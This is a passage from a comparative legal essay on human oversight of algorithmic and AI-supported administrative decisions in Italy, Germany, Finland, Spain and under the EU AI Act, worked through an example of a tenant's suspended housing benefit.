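Financial liability covers losses that an official's conduct causes to the state or the city. A prosecutor at the Court of Auditors can sue her for the loss, but here too only if she acted with intent or gross negligence. A reform in January 2026 narrowly defined gross negligence as a manifest breach of the law or a clear distortion of facts that the file establishes. The reform also limited how much of the loss a grossly negligent official has to repay.

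Criminal liability for poor oversight is new and will rarely concern a benefits office. Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) describes an offence that Legislative Decree 160/2026 added to the Criminal Code, effective 30 September 2026. Professional users of high-risk AI commit it if they intentionally omit human oversight measures and thereby endanger life, personal safety or state security. Designers and producers of such systems can also be guilty through gross negligence. The final text is more lenient towards users than towards makers, which makes sense because makers know more about their systems.

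The word "sole" in Article 14 therefore has a limited effect. It stops an official from blaming the machine, but nothing suggests that it releases the city from paying damages or a supplier from liability for a defective product.

### Blame without the means to check

One can still object that the rule puts responsibility on the wrong person. The caseworker did not choose the model, has never seen the data behind it and may have only a few minutes per file, yet she is responsible for the decision if the output is wrong. Article 14 could be read as writing the EDPS's "moral crumple zone" into law.

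The objection is weak as far as her financial liability is concerned, because the law requires the authority to train and equip her. If the city never taught her what the score meant, the city is responsible for that failure, and a court would struggle to find her own error grossly negligent. Under the government's draft of the second implementing decree, individuals would also not face the AI Act's fines merely for belonging to an organisation that broke the rules, according to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026).

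Article 14 sets no minimum training for the official and no minimum time per case, and it gives her no right to refuse to use a system that nobody has explained to her. The duty to equip her must be met from existing resources, and the same is true of the legislation that followed. The government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026) on the June draft of the decree describes its provisions as mainly organisational and without new costs for the public finances. Yet in the same month the cabinet (Consiglio dei Ministri) called training the enabling condition of the national AI strategy in its press release, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026).

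Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the lower house, argued that the government cannot bring AI into public administration without investing anything, and that nearly a third of municipalities in the south are insolvent or close to it. The majority rejected the party's amendment to put administrative procedures and decisions at the centre of the text. An opposition party has a political motive to stress a lack of funds, but a city in financial trouble can't spend much on training its housing staff.

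The liability rules may also encourage officials to follow the output. If the caseworker drops a flag that turns out to be correct, the city has paid money it did not owe, and the decision was hers. If she follows a flag that turns out to be wrong, the tenant bears most of the harm, and the caseworker can point to a reason in the file. Her risk is small in either case because gross negligence is unlikely, but she may not see it that way, and following the software will feel safer. A duty to train officials does little to change this unless the office also makes clear that it will support reasoned overrides.

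Conditions set by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, show what more specific duties might look like. Galetta and D'Ancona report its conditions for software that selects taxpayers for audits. The tax agency must check the quality of the data, and qualified staff must carefully assess whether a taxpayer's overall position is consistent before calling the taxpayer in. Unlike Article 14, these conditions specify when an official must check a case and what to check. The Garante also penalised INPS, the social security agency, for using software that gave workers' medical certificates a credibility score.

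### The decrees and guidelines of 2026

Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October 2026, fills in some of what Law 132 left open. *D.Lgs. 179/2026* (Lavori Pubblici, 2026) lists a chapter of sixteen articles on training, the professions, work, health care and public administration. *AI Act* (Mondaq) notes that the decree promotes training for public-sector employees, among many other groups. *Competenze e governance dell'IA* (In Terris, 2026) rightly insists that training must teach people to recognise a system's limits as well as operate it, and that this requires adequate investment.

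The decree is stricter with employers than Law 132 is with public authorities. Dagnino (2026), in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, explains that under Article 41 of the decree, a natural person must take the final decision when an employer uses certain high-risk AI systems to hire or dismiss people or to change their contracts. Otherwise the decision is void. He considers the addition modest because Article 22 of the GDPR already prohibited most such automated decisions, and because the new rule covers only the final step in recruitment, so software may still screen out applicants before anyone reads their CVs.

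Ettore Di Stefano, a lawyer quoted in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), expects that a human signature under the algorithm's decision will not be enough and that a company will have to show a real process behind it, with defined roles for those who assess and decide. The same article reports that job centres may use AI to advise jobseekers and match them to vacancies if people supervise it. An employee whose boss merely ratified a dismissal thus has a clear statutory consequence to rely on, while Article 14 offers nothing as definite to a tenant whose caseworker merely ratified a suspension.

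In March 2026 the government's digital agency, AgID (2026), put draft guidelines on developing AI systems out for consultation, with a section on how Law 132's principles apply to development and procurement. Its earlier three-year plan for public IT called for risk analysis, staff training and human oversight. These texts are meant mainly for the people who build and buy systems. They are still useful to the official, because those people decide whether her screen shows the reasons for a flag or only its colour.

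### The tenant's file in an Italian city

In version A, the flag comes from a learned model, so Article 14 applies. The caseworker may use the flag as a reason to open an inquiry, but the suspension has to be her own decision. Law 241 lets her establish the facts herself and ask the tenant to correct or complete his declaration. If she finds payslips that contradict what he declared, she can suspend payment and write down why. If she finds nothing, she should drop the proposal, because the model's probability isn't one of the facts that a statement of reasons must contain.

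The city must be able to show that it used the model and explain to the tenant how it works. He could also ask for the source code, but this right is more useful for the teachers' software than for a learned model, because he would learn very little from the model's code about why it picked him. The caseworker has to answer for the decision even if the city has never trained her to read the score. A court would probably blame the city for most of what went wrong, unless she signed without opening the file.

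In version B, the flag comes from fixed rules that compare two income figures. Article 14 probably doesn't apply, but the Council of State's requirements do. The tenant can demand to see the rule, including the margin and the three-month period, and can challenge it. A rule that ignores late wages arguably fails the court's test that the authority must provide even for improbable cases. The caseworker didn't write the rule, but she must be able to refute its result, so she has to ask whether wages were paid late before she relies on the gap. She also decides whether to suspend payment or wait. Her task is almost the same as in version A, but Article 14 probably doesn't oblige the city to train her for it.

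## How Germany, Finland and Spain reserve discretion for people

Italy's Article 14 keeps a person responsible for every administrative decision that AI supports, even when the official has nothing to choose. Germany, Finland and Spain let software decide a case without an official where the law fixes the outcome, but an official should decide where the law leaves the authority a choice. This approach is also human-centric, because it reserves discretion for people.

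### What section 35a allows

Bremen's state constitution has ranked people above technology and machines since 1947. German offices nevertheless automated routine mass procedures in the 1960s, and in 2017 federal law first allowed decisions with no human involvement. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) traces the 2017 change to a tax reform. Germany has three codes of administrative procedure, one general, one for tax and one for social benefits, because the finance and social ministries insisted on keeping their own. When parliament automated tax assessment in 2016, it added parallel provisions to the other two codes.

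Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative decision entirely on its own if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

The legal provision has to cover the particular kind of decision, so the legislature chooses which procedures are suitable, rather than the office that would save money. Few such provisions exist, and the best known cover vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which German households pay to fund public radio and television. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* reproduces the fee provision, which repeats the ban on discretion and margins of assessment.

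Discretion concerns what an authority does once the legal conditions are met, and it typically exists because the statute provides that the authority "may" act. A margin of assessment concerns whether the conditions are met. For example, a board grading an oral exam has to judge how good the answers were, and a court will not regrade them. In both situations, two careful officials could lawfully reach different results. The restriction therefore allows full automation only for decisions that a court can check completely.

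Even a bound decision can be wrong if the program doesn't collect a relevant fact. Parliament therefore added a sentence to section 24 of the act, the section that requires authorities to investigate the facts themselves. Under the new sentence, an authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions must consider facts the person has supplied if they matter to the case and the automatic procedure would miss them. The parliament of Baden-Württemberg, a southern state, adopted the same wording when it copied section 35a (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

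A man who receives a notice for the broadcasting fee might write back that his flatmate already pays it. The law charges the fee once per home, so the office has no discretion, but the online form may have no field for his point. Under section 24, the office cannot ignore his letter just because its software cannot read it. The duty covers only facts that could affect the result, and the general code does not prescribe how a person should raise them. The duty is not limited to full automation, so it also appears to apply when software prepares a decision and an official signs it.

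A breach of section 35a has limited consequences if the law left no discretion over the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars tend to consider such a decision unlawful but still valid until someone challenges it, and the breach may not matter if it could not have changed the result. But if software exercised discretion, the decision also has a substantive flaw and could be void.

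Most German states copied section 35a, but Bavaria's digital act of 2022 omits both of the section's conditions. It instead requires authorities to check regularly that their decision algorithms are appropriate and objective, and to offer advice and hearings in person, with contact details that are easy to find. Bavarian authorities therefore have more freedom to automate, while residents have a stronger claim to speak to a person.

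Schleswig-Holstein copied section 35a and also passed a general law on its authorities' use of data-driven software, the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz of 2022. The law covers systems such as learned models across subject areas, so each benefit or licence does not need its own provision. It distinguishes software that assists an official from software that takes over part of a task or decides by itself, and it gives priority to human action and supervision. A person can also raise a special objection, the "KI-Rüge" (AI complaint), to have a human review a decision that AI has made. The law comes closer than section 35a to a general code for officials who work with algorithmic outputs, but it applies only to one state's authorities.

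### How German tax offices check the software

Tax law gives the most detail on what officials still do when software decides most cases. Under section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code, tax offices may assess tax entirely by automated means unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. No further statute is needed. The calculation leaves little discretion because the tax follows from the income, but the income figure may be wrong. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the federal parliament's research service, describes the offices' duty to investigate the facts on their own initiative, including facts that favour the taxpayer. A program that accepts a taxpayer's entries unchecked does not carry out this investigation.

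Germany's solution is a risk filter. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rhineland-Palatinate state audit office, describes how it works for income tax. The filter checks each return for signs of risk, such as an item the taxpayer has declared for the first time or a figure that differs sharply from last year's. If it finds none, the tax office can issue the tax notice without any official learning what was in the return. If it finds any, it produces a note listing what the official should check. Staff are generally supposed to check only the points in these notes.

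Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets minimum conditions for such a filter. It must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must examine the matters it flags and be able to choose cases for full examination themselves. The authorities must also regularly review whether the filter is achieving its aims. These conditions have applied since 2017, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat the filter and its manual checks as current law in 2026.

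Random selection lets officials estimate how many errors the filter misses. If they examine only flagged returns, they learn how many flags were wrong, but nothing about errors in the returns that the filter passed. If the filter passes 100,000 returns as harmless, and officials fully examine 1,000 of these at random and find serious errors in 30, they can estimate that about 3,000 of the 100,000 contain serious errors. The estimate is valid only if officials look beyond the filter's notes, and the audit office in Rheinland-Pfalz confirms that random checks must not be limited to those notes.

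Because officials can pick cases themselves, they can use information that the filter lacks. An official who notices that a restaurant owner has opened a second branch can take his return out of the automatic process, even if the figures look normal. A taxpayer can also send his case to a person by filling in a special field on the return with information that he thinks an official should consider.

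Poor work on the randomly selected cases does more damage than poor work on an ordinary file, because errors that officials overlook in the sample make the filter look better than it is. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, a follow-up by the Bavarian audit office (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof), records that the state parliament's budget committee asked the government in June 2023 to report on concrete measures to improve how staff handled these cases. The finance ministry replied in November 2024 that it had taken such measures.

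The details of the filter remain secret where publication could endanger equal and lawful taxation, since a taxpayer who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. The Italian Council of State, by contrast, requires that a person be able to understand the algorithm. Secrecy does less harm here than it would if the filter decided the result, because an official has to examine the flagged item and can explain her own conclusion. But a taxpayer can hardly find out whether the filter unfairly targets people like him, and this may become harder with learned models, which the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* lists among the tools for scoring tax risks.

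### Finland's rules for automated decisions

Finland had a more pressing reason to legislate. Its tax administration was already issuing many automated decisions, and in 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised it for doing so without a proper basis in law. The Finnish constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their acts, but it was unclear who was responsible for a decision that no official had made.

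Parliament responded by adding a chapter to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, which has applied since May 2023. It allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if the matter contains nothing that the authority has judged in advance to need individual consideration. If part of the matter does need it, an official can assess that part and the software can complete the rest. For example, an official could decide whether illness excuses a student's slow progress, and the software could then calculate her grant.

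The software must follow rules that people have drawn up in advance, which excludes decisions by a learned model. Anyone dissatisfied with an automated decision must be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider it, and software may not decide that request. The authority must also tell people when it has decided their matter automatically.

The act on information management in public administration has separate rules on responsibility. Before an authority starts, it must document the rules that the software will apply, organise quality control and formally decide to introduce the procedure. Finnish officials are therefore responsible for the rules and their upkeep, while the Italian official is responsible for each result. The Finnish approach is sensible if the software only carries out instructions, because a mistake in a rule will affect everyone to whom it applies, and a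 person checking one file at a time might never notice it.

### The Spanish reserve of humanity

Spain's general law on the public sector, Law 40/2015, considers an administrative act automated if no public employee took part in it directly. The authority must decide in advance who will be responsible for programming, supervising and auditing the system. The law doesn't specify which decisions are suitable for automation, which has left room for regional statutes and a long debate among scholars.

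In Spain, Aragon excludes automation when a decision requires subjective criteria (Cerrillo i Martínez, 2026, *Spain*). Cerrillo i Martínez calls the automation of discretionary powers one of the most discussed questions in the field and quotes the scholar Juli Ponce Solé, who argues that "certain decisions must be reserved for humans to make". Ponce calls this a reserve of humanity, adapting a term lawyers have long used for matters that only parliament may regulate. Spain's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights, which is not binding, also reserves discretionary decisions for people unless the law provides otherwise with adequate safeguards.

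Ragone (2026), in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica*, distinguishes technical supervision of a system from a limit on which decisions an authority may delegate at all. Such a limit, or reserve, requires a person to make the decision, however well someone could supervise the software, whereas a duty of oversight in principle allows software to decide while a person watches and intervenes.

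One argument for the doctrine is that officials can feel empathy. Unlike a program, an official can imagine losing the money for next month's rent, and this may lead her to ask a question that is not on the form. The argument is weaker in an office where staff handle hundreds of files without meeting anyone, and empathy can also make officials kinder to people who resemble them. The argument supports keeping a person in the decision only if she has enough time and contact to learn something about the case.

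Another ground is fairness in the individual case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. People write rules with typical situations in mind, and parliament grants discretion so that someone can respond to a situation that nobody foresaw. Software applies what its authors anticipated or what it learned from past cases. This seems the firmest ground, because it depends on how rules and models work and requires no claim about what machines can feel. But software might learn to recognise unusual cases and pass them to officials, who would then need discretion only in those cases.

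The argument from legitimacy does not depend on the quality of the result. For Ragone, a decision's legal legitimacy comes from its attribution to a responsible person who can give reasons and answer for it. Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, argues that an AI system cannot take responsibility for a binding decision even if its text is identical to an official's. But this argument seems to rule out too much, because tax notices are also binding and Germany allows software to issue them. A defender of reserving discretion for people can reply that in a bound decision parliament has already made the choice, so the official answers only for the facts and the program.

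### Where discretion begins

All these rules depend on telling discretionary decisions from bound ones, which is harder than it looks from the definitions. Statutes often use terms such as "prevailing public interest". A German court will decide for itself whether there was such an interest, so legally the authority has no discretion and the decision is bound. But no program of fixed rules can apply the term reliably. Some scholars would therefore extend section 35a's ban to such terms, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the provision's history. The Finnish test handles the problem better because it depends on whether the case needs individual consideration, not on how the law classifies the power.

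Discretion can also exist in the statute but almost disappear in practice. If an authority issues internal guidelines on how its officials should use their discretion, equal treatment requires it to follow them in similar cases. Sometimes the circumstances leave only one lawful choice, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think automation may be lawful in that situation, and treat guidelines as a borderline case. If guidelines always made automation lawful, an authority could escape the ban by writing its own rules and then claiming that it had nothing left to decide.

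Huck objects to the ban itself because it ignores how much is at stake. Under section 35a, a statute may let software issue a bound decision that costs someone a large sum, but software may not waive a small fee if the waiver is discretionary. He proposes separating structured discretion, where officials apply standard criteria to many similar cases, from decisions that require a real balancing of interests. AI could then help prepare the structured decisions under strict conditions, while the others would remain with people. This would bring German law closer to a risk-tier approach, but would add another distinction that is hard to draw.

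### The official who only signs

Section 35a applies only if the whole procedure is automatic. If an official signs the decision at the end, the office therefore needs no special statute, even if the decision is discretionary. German law has recognised decisions made "with the help of" automatic equipment since 1976. Ludwigs and Velling note that it introduced exceptions for them from the duties to hear the person, observe formal requirements and give reasons. Legislators were then thinking of machines that printed large numbers of similar letters. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue that the exception from giving reasons should be read narrowly, because stating reasons helps to counter the opacity of automated decisions.

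This gap may matter more than the ban, because fully automated decisions are still rare outside tax while software that supports officials is common. Huck notes that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require an official to take the final decision personally or specify which steps she may delegate. Since March 2026 the federal government has been working with 17 municipalities to pilot AI agents that carry out several steps of a procedure by themselves, in areas including naturalisation, social administration and housing entitlements. Huck sees no reform of the act under way.

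The duty to give reasons offers some protection. Section 39 requires a decision to state the considerations that led the authority to it. Huck argues that if an official signs an AI draft without examining it, the letter meets this requirement in form only, because its reasons are probable text generated by the AI and played no part in anyone's decision. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, it is hard to prove what the official did with the file.

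### Does suspending the tenant's benefit involve discretion?

Under the invented benefits statute, the caseworker has no discretion in deciding whether there are "good grounds" to doubt the tenant's declared income, because this is a vague legal condition that a court can check in full. But the statute permits but does not require a suspension, so she still has to choose between suspending payment now and waiting for payslips.

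If the tenant lived in Germany, his file would come under the social code, because housing benefit is a social benefit there. Section 31a of that code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not mention discretion and requires no special statute. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that authorities themselves choose whether to automate under this rule. The need to choose between suspending and waiting should count as a reason to involve an official, but the protection is less explicit than in section 35a. The city might reply that its guidelines tell staff to suspend whenever the income gap lasts three months. That reply would fail once the tenant wrote that his employer had paid last year's wages late, because the office must consider facts that the automatic procedure would miss.

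The result is the same whether the flag comes from a learned model (version A) or from fixed rules (version B), because the decision is discretionary in both. The distinction would matter if parliament changed the statute to require the office to suspend payment once the gap exceeded a set margin for three months. In Finland, the software in version B could then probably decide alone, and the tenant could ask an official to reconsider. The model in version A could not, because people did not write its rules in advance. In Aragon, the statute's present wording would probably rule out automation in both versions, because judging "good grounds" takes more than an objective comparison of figures.

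In all three countries, the caseworker can take the case outside the rules on full automation by signing the proposal, but she must then satisfy the ordinary law on discretion. The German social code requires the authority to state the considerations that guided a discretionary decision. If she suspended payment because she believed she had to follow the flag, she did not exercise her discretion, and a court can annul the decision for that reason. Her letter should therefore explain why she did not wait for the payslips and how she weighed the tenant's need to pay his rent.

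## How the EU AI Act ties oversight to a risk class

The German, Finnish and Spanish rules depend on how much discretion the law allows in a particular case. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead requires human oversight of software in a class that legislators considered high-risk. The same duties therefore apply whether the software is used to decide a pension that follows directly from age and contributions or a hardship grant that an official may refuse.

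Much of the Act's structure comes from product-safety law. EU rules on lifts and toys require the maker to design a safe product before selling it. The AI Act does much the same for software, but it also covers violations of fundamental rights. A provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A benefits office is normally a deployer, though it can become a provider more easily than its officials might expect.

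Most of the Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. To find out whether these rules apply to its software, an authority has to establish whether the software counts as AI, whether the Act lists its use, whether an exemption applies and how old the system is.

### Software that infers and software that only calculates

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A program that refuses housing benefit to anyone whose savings exceed the legal limit is therefore not an AI system, because it only applies a limit that Parliament set and a programmer typed in. The Act does apply if the office uses software to work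 out from old files which patterns of savings tend to go with fraud, because the software infers those patterns rather than following rules that people wrote.

A program can fall under the Act even if people wrote its rules. Mir (2024), in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, reads the Act's definition of an AI system as broad enough to include advanced expert systems, which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. Such a system may combine hundreds of encoded statements to reach a result that none of them contains. The boundary between simple rules and an expert system is unclear, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition are not binding.

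Much of the software that authorities use for mass decisions is far from that border. Systems that meet Finland's condition that people must have drawn up the rules in advance are usually outside the Act, as the Italian teachers' software is. The Act therefore leaves out a lot of possible harm, since a wrong rule affects everyone to whom it applies.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, suggests a reason. It describes the risks that the high-risk duties address as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A fixed rule has fewer of these faults because a judge can read it and compare it with the statute, but only if the authority discloses it. The AI Act does not require disclosure, so the claimant has to rely on national law, such as the case law of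 Italy's Council of State.

### The list of high-risk uses

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. For public offices, the relevant part is mostly Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count.

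For benefits, the list covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The preamble gives housing assistance as an example. The policing entries include systems used to assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend. The migration entries include systems used to assess the risk a traveller poses or to help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. For the courts, the list covers systems that help judges research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts.

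Mir notes that Parliament tried and failed to add software for deciding administrative appeals to the list of high-risk uses. The entry on benefits may still cover an official who uses AI to reconsider a refused benefit, but probably no entry covers one who uses it on an objection to a building permit.

Article 5 bans systems that predict, based solely on a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime, however well officials oversee them. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. Whether police may use the software therefore depends partly on their own work on the case.

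The list of high-risk uses does not include taxation. According to the preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement. Germany's risk filter for tax returns would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties even if it used machine learning.

Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, argue that such classes can fail to reflect the stakes of a given case. They say a municipal tool that helps process library cards or minor housing subsidies is high-risk, while software that ranks child protection cases may not be. The library card is a doubtful example, since the list covers only *essential* assistance. The child protection example is better, because a family under investigation isn't applying for a benefit and a wrong ranking can leave a child in danger. The Commission can add uses within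 the eight areas, subject to scrutiny by Parliament and the Council, so it could close such a gap without a new law.

Whether a system matches an entry depends mainly on the purpose its provider states, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) from 19 May to 23 June 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national supervisors are expected to follow them.

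### Minor tasks and the profiling rule

A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. Article 6(3) contains four conditions, any one of which can be enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
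- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares an assessment, for example by translating documents.

These conditions could exempt many systems, because nearly every algorithmic output in a public office comes before an official's decision, and a supplier could call almost any score preparatory. To prevent this, the Act makes an exception: a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. The exception makes sense because a risk score gives the official a judgement of the claimant before she has read the file, while a translated payslip still leaves her to judge him herself.

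The two British tools that sorted applications show the difference, although the Act does not apply to the Home Office. Software that sorts files by complexity, such as by the number of missing documents, could qualify as a procedural or preparatory tool. The visa streaming tool assigned each applicant a risk level, so it evaluated people. If it counted as AI, its supplier could not have exempted it on the grounds that an officer made the decision.

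Drafting software is harder to classify. If a caseworker has decided to refuse a claim and uses the software to tidy up her reasons, it improves finished human work. If she asks for a draft before deciding, there is no finished work to improve, and the draft may influence her decision. The same product can be exempt or high-risk depending on when the official uses it, but the provider has to classify it before knowing how offices will use it.

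The provider alone decides whether the exemption applies. Parliament had wanted an authority to approve each exemption, but the final text only requires the provider to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified that registration but kept it, and national authorities can still request the assessment. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN says in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* that most providers will go wrong at this exemption. His firm sells compliance services and profits from such worries, but he is probably right, since a provider saves a lot of work by finding that its product is exempt. An authority that buys such a tool would do well to make the written assessment a condition of the contract.

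### Older systems and the new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were many national supervisory bodies, so the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed even if the standards are not ready.

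Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only once someone significantly changes its design. A private employer could therefore go on using an unchanged recruitment tool indefinitely. Systems for public authorities must comply by a final date even if they are unchanged. The 2024 text set that date at 2 August 2030 and gave the EU's large border and migration databases, including the ETIAS travel authorisation system, until the end of 2030. Mir suspects that legislators wanted authorities to recover the money they had already spent.

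Under the Omnibus preamble, this grace period applies to each type and model of system, so selling one unit before the deadline also covers later copies. A supplier that sells a benefit-scoring system to one city in autumn 2027 can sell the same version to another city in 2029. Caseworkers in the second city would use a newly bought system that the supplier did not have to design for human oversight.

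A city may retrain its model every year on new files, which changes whom the model flags but leaves its design much the same. It is unclear whether this retraining counts as a significant change of design. If it does not, a model could keep changing for years before the duties applied to it.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the means of oversight into the product, tell the deployer which measures to take, or both. What it must do depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 lists five things that the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

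- They can understand what the system is able to do and where it fails, and monitor it for malfunctions. A caseworker might need to know that a model works badly for self-employed people.
- They remain aware that they may rely too much on the output (automation bias).
- They can interpret the output correctly. An "80" on the screen might be a probability, or it might be the claimant's rank among all claimants.
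- They can decide in any particular case not to use the output, or to disregard, override or reverse it.
- They can intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 sets requirements for the product and for the information that comes with it. A caseworker must be able to override a flag, but the article does not oblige her to override a wrong one or to look at every file.

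The idea of a stop button seems to come from machinery. No city would let one caseworker switch off its benefits software, so caseworkers need a way to report faults to someone who can shut it down.

The requirement on automation bias is unusual for a design rule because a provider cannot guarantee that users will be aware of the bias. It can train them, show the system's error rate next to each flag, or hide the flag until the caseworker has recorded her own view. Experiments are needed to determine whether such measures work. Kastanas and Pavlidis think the Act leaves human oversight under-defined. They add that officials may find it impossible to review every case adequately in offices that process claims in large batches.

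Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so a colleague who only countersigns does not count. But EU or national law can set the rule aside as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where authorities have most use for the technology.

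Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must also, in most cases, obtain authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. The authorisation must come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. Police may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This ban is one of the Act's few direct limits on how an authority may reach a decision.

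### When the authority is also the provider

Many authorities will have to meet Article 14 themselves. Mir explains that an authority is the provider if it builds a system or commissions one to its own specifications, whether from a paid contractor or a university working for free. As provider, it must manage the risks, document the system, assess whether it conforms to the Act and design it for oversight. Mir welcomes this because it keeps responsibility from being diluted between the authority and its contractor. It also gives the authority control over what its officials see on their screens. But Kastanas and Pavlidis doubt that administrations without technical or legal expertise can carry out the assessment, and fear it could become a formality.

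An authority can also become a provider by changing a product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk task. A manager who told caseworkers to paste claimants' files into a chatbot and ask it whether the claimants qualified would probably put the authority in this position. The Omnibus obliges the original provider to help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Chatbot suppliers have a strong incentive to specify this, so the authority could have a provider's duties without this help.

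### What the authority owes its officials

The deployer's main oversight duty, set out in Article 26(2) (European Commission online edition), is to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The test of human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR also requires authority and competence, but the person must consider all the relevant data as well. An office whose well-trained officials have full power to override the system but rarely open a file could therefore satisfy Article 26 and still breach the GDPR.

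The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of files per official. It does not seem to require that the person who oversees the system also sign the decisions. A city could assign oversight to three specialists at headquarters who watch error rates, while the caseworkers who sign the letters receive much less training. This may be a good way to detect a faulty model, but it does not help a claimant whose unusual case is decided wrongly by a model that is usually accurate.

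An authority must also follow the provider's instructions and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervisors. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could show how often officials departed from the output, which is the kind of evidence the Austrian courts lacked. However, six months may be too short for a claimant who must first go through an internal appeal.

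Before first using a listed high-risk system, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment must describe where in its procedures the body will use the system, for how long and how often, whom this is likely to affect, and what harm could result. It must also describe how the body will put human oversight into practice and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. A benefits office, for example, would have to give some written account of what its caseworkers do with the system's flags, and a court could later compare that account with the logs.

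Mir reports that Parliament's version would have given representatives of the people affected six weeks to comment, but the final text dropped this. The Omnibus now lets authorities reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment they already carry out under the GDPR. The authority must register its use of the system with a summary of the assessment, and may not use a system that the provider has not registered. The public cannot see the entries for policing and migration.

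Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, sets a weaker duty on AI literacy that covers every AI system, whatever its risk class. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop this knowledge, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". The stated reason was the burden on smaller companies, but public authorities also benefit from the change.

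The training requirement in Article 26 is unchanged, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for executives, stresses that the Omnibus did not change the Act's core requirements. The change matters most for officials who use AI outside the high-risk class, such as a drafting tool or an audit filter in a tax office. Their employer could now probably comply by offering a voluntary online course, even if few of them finish it.

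### Who has to comply

These duties bind the deployer, which is the public body under whose control the official works, and not the official personally. If she approves a hundred flags without reading them, any breach of the Act is the public body's. She could also rely on Article 26 against her employer if it gave her neither training nor authority, because it would have failed in its own duty. Her personal responsibility comes from national law, such as Italy's rule that the human decision-maker alone is responsible.

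Enforcement against the authority may be weak, because each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to 1.5 million euros. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, can investigate and require changes, and anyone may complain to them. But Mir points out that this procedure serves to control systems and does not reverse the decision about the person who complains.

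### What the affected person can learn

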